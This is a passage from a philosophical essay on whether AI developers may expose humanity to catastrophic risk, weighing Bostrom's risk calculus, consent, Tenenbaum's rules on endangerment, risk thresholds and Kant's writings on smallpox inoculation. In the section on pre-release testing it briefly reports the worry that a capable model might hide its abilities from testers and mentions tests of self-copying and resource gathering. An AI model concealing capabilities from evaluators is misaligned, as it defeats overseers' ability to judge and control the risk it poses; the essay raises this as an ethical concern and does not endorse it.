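A defender of this view could start by contrasting AI's builders with a surgeon who takes one patient's organs to save five others. The builders hope to save everyone they put at risk, and they don't choose anyone to die for the rest. That is closer to operating on a patient for the patient's own good, so it seems wrong to accuse them of treating people merely as means.

The Formula of Humanity also requires us to make other people's ends our own as far as possible. People's ends differ, but nearly all of them depend on staying alive. A woman who wants to see her grandchildren grow up and a man who wants to finish a book will fail if they die first. Someone who cures them helps with everything they are trying to do, without having to judge which of their plans are worthwhile.

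Disease and ageing also strengthen Kant's argument against the man who helps nobody, since almost everyone will eventually need help with them. Suppose it were a law of nature that people who could develop a cure always refused to try if the attempt was dangerous. Anyone who willed that law would also will that others abandon them when they fell ill.

Bostrom calculates which choices would lengthen the lives of people alive today, but he does not argue that anyone owes them longer lives, that endangering them for their own benefit respects them as ends, or that refusing to build superintelligence would fail Kant's test.

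The argument from universal law doesn't settle how much danger is too much. Nobody could will a world in which people never give help that involves danger, because that would rule out ambulances and most of medicine. But a rational person could will a law against rescue attempts that are likely to kill the people they are meant to save. The argument also doesn't support AI in particular if slower or safer research could eventually produce the same cures.

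The claim that the same people bear the risk and receive the benefit is also true of humanity as a whole but less secure for individuals, who differ in how much they would gain relative to what they could lose. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's formula, someone with five years left should accept up to an 80% risk of immediate death, but someone with 70 years left should accept only 22%. If the builders launched at a 50% risk, they would endanger the young for the sake of the old, which is the kind of trade the surgery comparison was supposed to avoid.

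If success gave everyone another 1,400 years of life, the two limits would be 99.6% and 95%, and the conflict would almost disappear. So this part of the Kantian case is most convincing if the most optimistic forecasts are correct.

### Whether the patient agreed

Surgery ordinarily requires the patient's consent. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency, but only because there is no time to ask, and that exception does not apply to humanity, which is conscious. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he thinks the omission suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". He has in mind the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, including people in countries that have no AI companies of their own.

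Häggström also doubts that the calculation captures what people want, because it is mostly about the length and quality of their own lives, and people also care about their children and about what happens after they die. He thinks that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, but it is hard to imagine people voting for a 20% risk in a referendum.

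Bostrom does discuss one such preference, people's concern for their relatives. A grandmother might want to delay superintelligence for the sake of her grandchildren, who have longer to live without it, while the grandchildren might want to hurry for her sake. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out, and perhaps they do if all that matters is how long each family member lives. But the grandmother may also want the world to continue after she dies, and the grandchildren have no wish that cancels this one. Bostrom accepts that people have this preference, but says it belongs in a separate analysis, which he has not yet done.

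A defender of the calculation could say that people are confused, and that on reflection they would agree with its result. Häggström replies that this is paternalism. He accepts some paternalism, but not imposing a 95% chance of killing everyone in order to give people very long lives. The objection damages the Kantian version even more than Bostrom's, because Kant leaves it to other people to decide what counts as their happiness. A builder who claims to be serving their ends therefore cannot ignore what they say those ends are.

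Bostrom has replied to the complaint about consent that working out the risks of surgery beforehand is useful even though the patient presumably makes the final decision. He says the same is true of AI, whoever ought to decide. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation. He added that the real decision will probably come from a process that is less than fully legitimate, so the practical question is which way each participant should try to nudge it. But a company building superintelligence helps to impose the risk if it nudges the process towards an earlier launch, and a longer average life does not show that it has the right to do that.

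## The view that some risk may be run on conditions

Even the strict position has to allow some risk, since otherwise nobody could drive or cross a street. People who hold the middle position start from this fact and think AI developers may expose others to some risk, but only if the risk is small enough and the terms are fair to those who bear it. Developers who slow down for safety seem to believe something similar.

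This view sounds like common sense, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks the duty not to kill is absolute. A person either keeps an absolute duty or breaks it, and it is not obvious whether taking a 3% chance of killing a stranger breaks it.

### Absolute duties and uncertain acts

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) describe a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose that killing an innocent person is always wrong, but killing a would-be murderer to protect his victims is not. The rescuer can't tell whether the skier is a murderer or doesn't know what he is about to do. The problem is how likely the skier's innocence must be before the duty not to kill the innocent forbids the shot.

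*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers several answers, none of them comfortable. If it is wrong to shoot whenever there is any chance that the skier is innocent, the same reasoning forbids almost everything people do. If the duty applies only when the rescuer is certain that the skier is innocent, it will hardly ever apply, because people are almost never certain of anything. The remaining answer is a cut-off probability somewhere in between.

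Suppose a rule forbids any act with more than a 1% chance of killing an innocent person, whatever good the act would do. A company is considering two unrelated experiments, each with a 0.9% chance of killing a bystander. The rule allows either one on its own. But the chance that neither kills anyone is 0.991 × 0.991, or 98.21%, so doing both carries a 1.79% risk, which the rule seems to forbid. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because there will always be pairs of acts that each fall just below it but together exceed it.

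Huemer's own example is criminal justice. No court could convict anyone if it required absolute certainty, and any court that accepts less will almost certainly punish an innocent person eventually. If knowingly punishing the innocent is always wrong, it seems wrong to set up courts at all.

A cut-off also doesn't rank the acts it forbids. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, a paper about which moral rules to build into AI systems, D'Alessandro gives the example of a system forced to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction. Both are far over any sensible limit, but it matters a great deal which one the system chooses.

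The simplest reply is to ignore very small chances of breaking a duty, which Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls discounting. This lets absolutists drive, but ignoring each small chance separately caused the trouble with the two experiments. The philosopher Martin Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones. That is unlikely to help AI companies, since it would be odd to call a catastrophe abnormal when some of the people building the technology expect it.

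Other philosophers reply that we owe our duties to particular people, not to groups. On this view, if the risk to each person is small enough, nobody has a complaint, even if someone is almost certain to die. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives a good counterexample, in which driving to the shops for running shoes would make your car release a virus. Exactly one person on Earth is not immune at any moment, and the virus would spread rapidly around the world until it found and killed someone. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, but driving is still clearly wrong. So a company cannot excuse a risk merely by spreading it over all of humanity.

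### Tenenbaum's Kantian reply

Tenenbaum thinks the whole puzzle rests on a mistake. For Kant, moral rules apply to what people intentionally do, not to outcomes multiplied by their probabilities. A 3% chance of killing someone is therefore not 3% of a killing. It is a different kind of act, such as endangering someone, and needs a rule of its own. Tenenbaum gives a sample set:

- One ought not to kill.
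- One may not endanger someone's life except to secure a very significant good.
- One may impose trivial risks on others to secure small goods.

Under these rules, a high-speed car chase might be permissible to stop a murderer but not to get an apology from a rude driver. Parents may take a child white-water rafting but may not hold a baby out of a top-floor window for fresh air.

Tenenbaum argues that "endangering" is not just a vague word for a range of probabilities. Someone with terrible aim might be less likely to kill a man by shooting at him from ten metres away than by driving him home. Yet in Tenenbaum's view, only the shooting counts as endangering him, even if the purpose in both cases is to amuse a baby.

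He also answers the problem of the two experiments. If someone fires six revolvers at Mary once each, with one bullet in each gun's six chambers, the chance of hitting her with at least one bullet is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%. That is about the same as the chance of hitting her by firing one revolver once with four bullets in it. Splitting the risk into six shots makes no moral difference, because anyone who plans all six is doing one very dangerous thing.

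Tenenbaum describes a man who sometimes takes his dog to work, where one colleague is severely allergic to dogs. She is in danger only if she gets stuck in a lift with the dog, which is very unlikely. If it happened, the man could fairly call it a tragic coincidence. Then he gets a job operating the lift. Each ride is as safe as before, but if he brings the dog every day, an accident is likely eventually, and he could no longer call it a coincidence. Tenenbaum accepts that each ride can be permissible when the whole series is not, a result Huemer finds paradoxical. I find this convincing about the lift, and it applies naturally to a company that plans to release one model after another.

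This view is vague, since nobody can say exactly when a trivial risk becomes a dangerous one. The vagueness may not matter much for AI. A 3% chance of killing everyone is not a trivial risk on any reading, so a company that thinks its AI carries that risk would need a very significant good to justify building it. Curing most diseases might be such a good.

But Tenenbaum's rules are only illustrations, and elsewhere in the paper he uses a stricter one, that nobody may seriously endanger a bystander even in self-defence. If I may not seriously endanger a bystander to save my own life, it is hard to see how a company may do so to develop medicines. The company's best answer is that the bystanders would get the medicines too.

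The account also requires builders to have certain knowledge. Tenenbaum imagines an owner who charges children to pet Larry, a llama that does not spit. The owner knows this, so he can honestly reassure the parents of a girl who hates being spat on. Then he learns that she has an allergy, and that llama saliva would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. He has no new evidence about Larry, but it no longer seems right to say he knows Larry won't spit.

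AI companies are in a similar position when they test a model before releasing it. Häggström notes that in 2023 OpenAI judged GPT-4 "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and released it. That level of confidence is enough when the worst outcome is an embarrassing chatbot, but Häggström doubts that testing can provide much more for dangerous systems, because no set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a capable model might hide its abilities from the testers. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

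### A limit of 2%

Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter" is the highest risk he would accept, which he puts at 2%. This is a judgement about how much danger is worth accepting, and people easily confuse it with his estimate of how likely AI is to destroy humanity, which is also 2%. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson jokes that he got the estimate by taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends would find sane, and 0.1%, which everyone else would find sane.

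As Häggström reports it, Aaronson's limit covers the continued development of AI as a whole, so Häggström's warning about accumulating risk is aimed at companies that might apply the limit to every new model. To keep the total risk of 35 independent releases below 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.058%, or one in 1,700. The companies would also have to share the 2%, because if five of them each ran a 2% risk, the total would be 9.6%.

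These calculations assume that the risk from each release is independent of the others. If there were a 2% chance that everyone's safety methods had the same fatal flaw, and the first release would expose it, all 35 releases together would carry only a 2% risk. But new models are usually more capable than old ones, so a flaw might do no harm for years and then become fatal. Surviving the early releases is some evidence that the methods work, though weaker evidence than if the models stayed the same.

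A total limit is clearly better than a separate limit for each model. But it leaves open why 2% is the right number, and why other people, who would also bear the risk, should be bound by it.

### Fair terms

A limit might bind other people if they had agreed to it. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks nothing counts as informed consent if it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". When a project affects everyone, that right amounts to a veto. If one person in a billion objected to advanced AI, eight people could block it for the rest of the world. Somebody objects to nearly every airport, dam and power line, so a general veto would have prevented most of the technological progress that made people richer.

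Any condition weaker than a veto for everyone exposes some people to a risk they refused. People who lose a vote about a dam can move out of the valley, but nobody can move away from a superintelligence or from a scheme to cool the whole planet, which Häggström considers perhaps the closest comparison in the literature. He demands consent through well-informed elections, which would still leave the losing side unable to escape the risk.

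Hansson has proposed a different test. He thinks you have a right not to be endangered by other people, which they may override only if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. Driving is the standard example. Drivers endanger one another, but they all get to travel, and even people who never drive benefit from deliveries and ambulances. Drivers don't need each pedestrian's permission, because each pedestrian gains from the arrangement.

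AI is a less equal exchange, since a few companies endanger everyone and hardly anyone can endanger them in return. The companies might make up for this by sharing the benefits, for example by guaranteeing new treatments to people who cannot pay. A forecast that cures will eventually become cheap would not be enough, because Hansson's test applies to the system people actually live under.

The test must also hold for every person, so an average gain like the one in Bostrom's simple model would not satisfy it. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 22%. That limit would also apply to people with only five years left, and people with more than 70 would lower it further. Those who care about more than the length of their own lives might not gain at any risk close to 22%.

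Whether a risk may be run also depends on what we compare it with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. She has three drugs. One will relieve the complaint without curing it, one will cure it completely, and one will kill the patient, but she cannot tell the last two apart. She should obviously prescribe the first, although she knows that one of the others would be better.

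A pedestrian who benefits from cars gains nothing from drunk driving. A fair exchange of risks can justify only the danger that people must accept to get the benefit. A company that could make its system safer by waiting would therefore have to show why the people exposed to the risk are better off if it doesn't wait.

### When the stakes are large enough

Threshold deontology is the view that moral constraints hold until the good at stake is large enough, and then give way. The threshold is an amount of good, not a probability. The view is attractive because strict absolutism forbids killing one innocent person even to save a million, which many people find hard to accept. D'Alessandro describes a closely related view, moderate deontology, on which the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them, but not infinitely stronger. On that view, it would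 be wrong to kill one person to save another, but perhaps not to save a million.

It is possible to turn this into a limit on risk. Suppose that killing one person is justified only if it saves at least k others, and make the generous assumption that a successful superintelligence would save everyone alive today from a death they would otherwise suffer. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it will on average save (1 − x) × 8 billion people and kill x × 8 billion. The first number must be at least k times the second, so

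x ≤ 1/(k + 1)

| Lives saved that would justify killing one person | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 49 | 2% |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.0001% |

On these assumptions, Aaronson's 2% corresponds to thinking that saving 49 people can justify killing one. Someone who would kill one person to save a million, but not to save fewer, should refuse any risk above about one in a million.

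The formula treats a risk to everyone as if it were a certain killing of some, which Tenenbaum would reject. It also overstates the case for building AI if success would save only some of the people alive today. But it shows how much two people can disagree even when both say that a large enough benefit could justify the risk.

Threshold deontology in its simplest form is more permissive than the table suggests. Once the stakes pass the threshold, the constraint disappears and only consequences count. With eight billion lives at stake, the threshold may well have been passed already, and counting lives equally would then allow a 50% risk. Someone who adopts this view as a compromise could therefore end up close to Bostrom's position.

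They might avoid this by saying that only the need to prevent a disaster can lift the constraint, and that ordinary deaths from disease don't count as a disaster. D'Alessandro's definition does refer to "sufficiently large negative consequences" rather than benefits. But this returns to the question of whether disease is a great enough evil, which Jonas did not settle.

### Kant on smallpox

Kant had to consider whether people may risk death to avoid it. In the eighteenth century, doctors protected healthy people against smallpox by inoculating them with pus from a smallpox patient, which usually caused a milder illness followed by immunity. Hervé (2024), in *Kant à l’épreuve de l’inoculation de la petite vérole*, a study of the episode, puts the death rate at 10 to 20% for natural smallpox and between one in 400 and one in 50 for inoculation. Edward Jenner's much safer vaccine, made from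 cowpox, arrived only at the end of the century.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, just after condemning suicide, Kant asks whether inoculation is permitted, but he does not answer (6:424). A person who chooses inoculation endangers his life in order to preserve it. Kant thinks this person's position is more doubtful than a sailor's, because the inoculated person brings on the disease himself, while the sailor "at least does not arouse the storm to which he entrusts himself" (translation used in Ramsauer 2026, *Kant's Casuistical Questions*).

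In August 1799 a young count, Fabian Emil zu Dohna, wrote to Kant about his fiancée, who had never had smallpox. A nineteen-year-old in the family had just died of it, and the fiancée had decided to be inoculated. The count thought inoculation was permissible, because doing nothing left her open to a worse infection at a worse moment, but he wanted to know what the moral law said. He promised to delay the procedure as long as he could. Borges (2023) reproduces the letter in *Kant e o teste de vacinas experimentais em seres humanos*.

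In April 1799, a physician named Juncker, who was planning to eradicate smallpox, wrote to several professors of philosophy, including Kant. He got no reply from Kant and tried again in June 1800. Kant then started to draft a reply, intending to "calm the fire alarm" over the question, but never finished it. Four fragments survive, and some sentences break off in the middle.

Kant suggests that Providence uses smallpox and war to keep states from becoming overcrowded. George (1988), in *The Liberal Tradition, Kant, and the Pox*, is sure that Kant took this idea from Malthus, whose essay on population had recently appeared. Kant also infers that inoculation must be permitted, since the government recommends it. He concedes that leaving smallpox to nature puts people in more danger than bringing it on deliberately. But he asks whether one may put others in either danger, "with or without" their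 consent, for some good to humanity. He assigns the problem to a "moral jurist", a term that, according to Hervé, he never uses elsewhere.

Scholars disagree about whether Kant would have judged inoculation permissible. Ramsauer thinks the notes imply that it would be wrong, because Kant treats better odds of survival as a mere advantage, and no advantage can outweigh the duty not to risk one's life. Borges reports that Yvonne Unna also thinks inoculation would be wrong on Kant's view, since it uses a person as a means, while Werner Euler thinks Kant favoured it because it was more likely to save a life than to end one. Borges finds Euler more convincing.

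Ramsauer may be right about the notes, but the argument he finds there is poor. The "advantage" of inoculation is staying alive, which is what the duty is meant to protect. A person who chooses the safer of two dangers is not giving up duty for pleasure or profit. Kant's friends do not seem to have deferred to him. George notes that Kant also opposed Jenner's vaccine, and that in 1801 his friend Motherby inoculated a vaccinated boy to see whether the vaccine worked.

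The fragments are more useful on risks to other people. The count's fiancée was deciding for herself, but Juncker wanted to inoculate whole populations, including children too young to agree. Hervé thinks this change of scale defeated Kant, whose question in the book concerned only a duty to oneself. She herself holds that endangering some people to save others, however few, would treat the population as bodies of little value. She also cites Kant's remark in an earlier essay that a government that imposes its own idea of welfare on its subjects is the worst despotism imaginable.

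Schulting (2022), in *Vaccination, Autonomy, and 'Moral Recklessness'*, argues from a broadly Kantian standpoint that vaccination can be a moral duty even if a law requiring it would infringe people's rightful freedom. So even if each of us would be right to accept a danger, it does not follow that someone else may impose it on us.

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery resembles the count's argument, since both are arguments for accepting a smaller danger now to escape a greater one later. Kant would probably have allowed the surgery, because in the same discussion of suicide he permits amputating a diseased organ that threatens a person's life.

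But Bostrom's patient is already dying, whereas the fiancée was healthy, as most people alive today are, and might never have caught smallpox. Bostrom could reply that people today, though healthy, cannot hope to escape the danger as she could, because they are certain to die of something if medicine stays as it is. That is a fair point about the size of the danger, although most of them would not die for decades.

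The comparison with inoculation is less favourable to him in other ways. Doctors had counted the deaths from inoculation, so they knew roughly how dangerous it was. Inoculating eight million people at a risk of one in 200 would kill about 40,000, but doctors could stop early if the results were worse than expected. A superintelligence with the same risk would probably kill nobody, but if it did go wrong, nobody could halt it partway to limit the deaths.

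The fiancée could also refuse, although, as Ramsauer notes, the newly inoculated could still infect those around them. People who refuse superintelligence are like those neighbours, because they face the danger whatever they decide. In the fragments, Kant does not say whether exposing the neighbours would be wrong. But he had already accepted that the death rates favoured inoculation when he asked whether anyone may endanger others for a good purpose, so he evidently did not think the rates settled that question.

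## Does exposing people to AI risk break a perfect duty?

Kant's fragments leave open whether anyone may endanger other people for a good purpose. Under the strict position on AI, nobody may do so without those people's agreement, mainly because of the ban on treating people merely as means. The case for this position therefore depends largely on what that ban covers.

Suppose a company in California trains a dangerous model to find cures for cancer. A farmer in Peru has never heard of the company and has no say in what it does. If the company loses control of the model, she will die along with everyone else. The company is clearly endangering her, but whether it is using her is much less certain.

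### Consent and shared ends

O'Neill (2004) holds in *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief* that we use people as mere means when we involve them in a scheme they could not in principle consent to. The clearest case is Kant's example of the deceived lender.

Nobody has deceived the farmer, and she could agree to the company's plan if someone explained it to her. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter version of O'Neill's test, under which people can consent to being treated a certain way only if they could prevent it by refusing. A mugger's victim cannot consent in this sense, because the mugger will take the money whatever the victim says. The farmer cannot stop the company by refusing either, so under this version the company may be treating her merely as a means.

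The stricter version also prohibits acts that are not wrong. A passer-by who resuscitates an unconscious jogger gives the jogger no chance to refuse. Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, adds that O'Neill applies her test to anyone an action affects, even people the agent has no use for. If I ignore a drowning man, he cannot agree to my policy of never helping anyone, but it would be odd to say I am using him.

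Another test is whether the other person could share the agent's end. According to *Treating Others Merely as Means* (Papadaki, 2016), the philosopher Samuel Kerstein drew on ideas from Allen Wood and O'Neill to formulate both this test and the consent test. In one version, people cannot share an end if it would defeat another end that they are unwilling to give up. The test applies to the agent's immediate end. A surgeon who removes a healthy man's heart may ultimately want to save lives, but her immediate end is to get his heart, and he cannot share that end if he is unwilling to give up his plan to attend his daughter's wedding.

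The company wants a model that can find cures. The farmer could want that too without giving up any of her own plans, since the company is not trying to cause a catastrophe. So on this test, the company is not treating her merely as a means. This is a weak defence, because a drunk driver could say the same about the pedestrians on his route. He is trying to get home, and they could want that too without giving up any of their own plans.

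The test can also be too strict. A tennis player who wants to win a tournament cannot share her opponent's end of winning it, but her opponent does nothing wrong by beating her.

*Treating Others Merely as Means* (Kerstein, 2009) tries to avoid such results by combining the two tests. Roughly, you treat someone you are using merely as a means if you cannot reasonably believe either that they can consent or that they can share your end. By this test, the tennis player does not treat the opponent merely as a means, because the opponent agreed to the match. Neither does someone who lies to his sister-in-law to keep his wife's birthday party a surprise, because the sister-in-law would want the surprise to succeed. Kerstein adds an exception for victims who defend themselves, for example by pushing one mugger into another.

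The company does not meet Kerstein's condition, because the farmer can share the end of finding cures. But Kerstein offers it only as a sufficient condition, so failing to meet it does not prove the company innocent. Papadaki thinks the simpler tests survive his objections. A more basic difficulty is that all these tests are supposed to separate acceptable uses of a person from unacceptable ones, and the company may not be using the farmer at all.

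### A plan that does not need the farmer

In a later definition reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein says you use someone if you do something to or with them to achieve your end and intend their presence or participation to help. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers may foresee that bystanders will die, but he does not use the bystanders. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a falling child does not use the spectator, who is only in the way. The farmer is not even in the way, since the model would find the same cures if she had never been born.

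Philosophers have debated this kind of case for decades using thought experiments about runaway trolleys. In one, a trolley is about to kill five workmen, and a bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may switch it. But most think it would be wrong to save the five by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley.

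In another paper from the same year, *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, Kleingeld explains the difference by the part the one man plays in the agent's reasoning. On her account, you use someone merely as a means if you use them without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their actual consent. Someone who pushes the man off the bridge needs his body to stop the trolley, while the bystander at the switch needs only another track to send it down and would prefer that no one were on it.

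The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that this explanation fails if the side track loops back towards the five. The trolley would then kill them unless the one man's body stopped it. Thomson thought that the bystander would be using him in this case, but that a distant piece of track could hardly make a permissible act forbidden.

Kleingeld replies that two people could turn the trolley onto the loop for different reasons. Tili is willing to use anyone to save more lives, and turns it so that the man's body will stop it. Manuela refuses to use anyone without their consent, and turns it because fewer people will die on that side. She knows that the man's body will stop the trolley, but this isn't part of her reason. Tili would also push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, but Manuela would not.

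Some readers will find this too convenient, since Manuela's plan fails without the man. The company's defence doesn't depend on such a fine distinction, because its plan would succeed without the farmer. But this shows at most that the company doesn't use her. Kleingeld says explicitly that an act can be wrong even if it uses nobody, and even in the original case she doesn't conclude that the bystander may turn the trolley. The company also creates a new danger, whereas the trolley was already moving when the bystander found it.

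*Can Kant tell us what to do?* (2023) argues that even the bystander uses the man on the side track. She turns the trolley because fewer people are on that track, so she cannot leave him out of her reasoning. The article reconstructs her plan as minimising deaths by causing the smaller group's deaths, which makes those deaths a means. It concludes that the only acceptable principle is to strive to save everyone, even when this is impossible.

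This seems wrong about the bystander. Turning the trolley is her means, and the man's death is a harm she weighs against five other deaths. If he jumped clear, her plan would work even better. The objection is weaker still against the company, which doesn't need anyone to die and hopes nobody will. The article makes a better point when it adds that a plan that allows for people's deaths may fail to respect their worth even if it doesn't use them.

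### People the company might use

The company may well be using other people. If it releases an untested model to find out how it fails, its customers serve as experimental subjects, and their mistakes and injuries are the data. Kleingeld compares her account to the rules for medical research, which allow scientists to use only volunteers who understand the experiment's purpose and what it involves. A customer who ticks a box without reading the terms has not consented in this sense.

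Her account is demanding in another way. She imagines a dictator who forces prisoners, one of whom happens to be willing, into dangerous experiments. The dictator still uses the willing prisoner merely as a means, because the dictator would have gone ahead even if he had objected. So a company cannot excuse itself by pointing out that most of its customers would have agreed to the test.

This creates a problem for Barnett's argument that people make technologies safer by using them and learning from accidents. A company that releases a model in order to learn from accidents uses the victims as a source of information, whereas a company that sells a model for profit and happens to learn from an accident does not, even if the two releases look identical from the outside.

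Deception is a simpler case. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said AI executives tone down their fears for the press. If a company tells regulators its model is safer than the company believes, so that they won't stop it, the company uses them much as Kant's borrower uses the lender. This breaks a perfect duty, no matter how many diseases the model later helps cure.

The company may also have trained its model on things the farmer posted online. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether using information about someone counts as using the person.

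Exposing people to the risk of catastrophe is not one of these wrongs. If the company recruited informed volunteers, told regulators everything and paid for its data, it would no longer be using people merely as means, but the farmer would be in as much danger as before.

### Wrongs that need no using

The most obvious duty that might protect the farmer is the duty not to kill. It is a perfect duty, but it does not follow obviously from the Formula of Humanity. A review of Kerstein's *How to Treat Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Kantians respect the capacity for rational agency rather than life as such, so it is less obvious why the formula forbids killing than why it forbids deceit. The reviewer suggests that killing may be wrong because it frustrates a person's agency. A catastrophe would certainly frustrate the farmer's agency by ending everything she was trying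 to do.

But endangering the farmer is different from killing her. If Tenenbaum is right that endangering someone falls under a separate and less strict rule, then exposing the farmer to a risk of death does not by itself break the duty not to kill.

O'Neill suggests one qualification, because she thinks people's real intentions include the normal and predictable results of what they do. A couple who use no contraception, for example, cannot credibly say that they never meant to have children. Likewise, if catastrophe were the normal result of building superintelligence, the company could not credibly say that it only meant to cure cancer. It could say so if the risk were 3%, because catastrophe would not then be the normal result.

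Kant's political philosophy offers a better argument. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that everyone is born with one right, the right to freedom. He defines freedom as independence from constraint by another person's choice, as far as this is compatible with everyone else's freedom (6:237). The duty to respect this right is perfect and enforceable.

Exposing someone to a risk of harm may be enough to violate a perfect duty. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire. The neighbour loses nothing and never finds out, but the man has surely wronged him by staking his life on a gamble he didn't choose. The company does something similar to the farmer, though for a better reason and perhaps at better odds.

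Drivers also endanger people without asking them, so the right cannot forbid all risk. Kant's proviso about everyone else's freedom helps explain how driving differs from taking catastrophic risks with AI. Everyone can drive under the same rules and still go about their lives. But suppose a rule allowed any company to take a 3% chance of killing everyone. If a hundred companies did so, and the risks were independent, humanity would have about a 5% chance of surviving.

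A government could avoid this by licensing one company and forbidding the rest, but the United States has no authority to let that company put a farmer in Peru at risk.

Some Kantians would say that violating her rights already treats her merely as a means, so the original charge was correct. Japa Pallikkathayil holds a view of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* give the counterexample of a fleeing criminal who violently pushes someone out of his way, which violates her rights but does not use her. The duty is strict either way, so it matters little whether violating someone's rights also counts as treating her merely as a means.

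The company might also fail to treat the farmer as an end. *Blind Spots*, a draft paper, describes how this can happen without using anyone, by treating people as irrelevant or as mere obstacles. A company that never asked what its model might do to people outside its market would treat the farmer as irrelevant.

The company breaks an imperfect duty if it merely neglects to further the farmer's ends, but if it disregards her standing as a person, it violates the duty of respect, which Kleingeld counts as perfect. Disregarding her violates that duty even if harm is improbable, because the fault lies in the company's reasoning. For the same reason, the objection doesn't apply to a company that studied the danger to her, spent heavily on reducing it and went ahead partly for her benefit. Although that company might be making a terrible mistake, it would not be treating her as irrelevant.

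### The legal right to life

International law protects people from some risks whether or not anyone is using those people as a means. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the right to life already obliges governments to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

The right to life is not absolute. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary" killing, which includes killing that is out of proportion to its purpose or that less harmful means could have avoided. The Covenant binds states rather than companies, so Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on a state's duty to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats from private companies. A state may also be responsible for harm abroad that comes from its own territory, which would cover the farmer.

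A probability of harm can be enough to breach this duty. The UN Human Rights Committee says that a state can violate the right to life even if the threat never kills anyone. In a case against Australia, it considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes.

The extension to AI is plausible but not settled. In cases about police protection, the European Court has required a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life. The Human Rights Committee explicitly endorsed precaution under uncertainty for environmental threats, not for AI. Druzin and colleagues judge the risk by its worst outcome when they say that no purpose could justify AI development if it led to extinction. People disagree about whether better medicine is worth a small chance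 of extinction, but hardly anyone thinks it is worth extinction itself.

This legal duty is not clearly perfect or imperfect in Kant's sense. Courts can enforce it, at least in principle, but it leaves each state considerable room to choose how to protect people, much as an imperfect duty does. A state might comply by licensing and supervising AI companies rather than closing them. UNESCO has encouraged governments to use AI to protect the right to life by improving health.

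### What is left of the case against building

If the company uses nobody merely as a means, the strict position loses its most familiar argument but keeps its best one, which is the farmer's objection that a stranger has no right to gamble with her life. This objection doesn't depend on how many people the model might cure, because Kant says right takes no account of the ends people have in mind when they act (6:230). So a company with no authority over her cannot justify a serious risk of killing her by promising better medicine.

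But the objection depends on how large the risk is and who has authorised it. The company could answer it by making the risk as ordinary as the risk of driving, or perhaps by getting permission from institutions that represent everyone at risk. If the complaint were that the company was using her without her consent, making the model safer would not answer that complaint.

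## Do perfect duties always prevail over imperfect ones?

Suppose the company violates the farmer's right by putting her life at risk. It might admit this and still say that the cures justify it. People often accept such excuses in everyday life. For example, a doctor may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to treat someone hurt in a car crash. Keeping promises is one of Kant's perfect duties, while helping the injured falls under beneficence, an imperfect duty. So this case looks like a counterexample to the third premise of the strict position, that an imperfect duty never licenses anyone to breach a perfect one.

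Kant seems to have accepted the premise anyway. It is much less clear that his theory gives him any reason to.

### What Kant wrote about conflicts

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant denies that two duties can conflict (6:224). A duty is something a person must do, and no one can be required to do two things that exclude each other. Grounds of obligation, however, can conflict. A ground of obligation is a moral consideration that would make an act a duty if no stronger one opposed it. The doctor has one ground for going to lunch and another for staying with the patient, but only one duty. Kant adds that the stronger ground prevails, but he doesn't explain what makes a ground strong.

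Taken alone, this passage would excuse the doctor, but Kant is stricter in other passages that Salam brings together. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant distinguishes what other people's needs require of me from what their rights require, and counts only the second as "essential" duties (5:159). In a handwritten note in his copy of an ethics textbook, he says that perfect duties have "the upper hand" when they conflict with imperfect ones (19:308).

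Notes from Kant's lectures give an example (27:537). A friend who once helped me is now in trouble. I owe him gratitude and could give him money, but I have set that money aside to pay a debt. My creditor is rich and could easily wait. Kant says I must still pay the debt because it "binds absolutely", and the considerations on the other side then lose their weight. He likewise disregarded the size of the benefit when he rejected the physicians' experiments on a condemned criminal.

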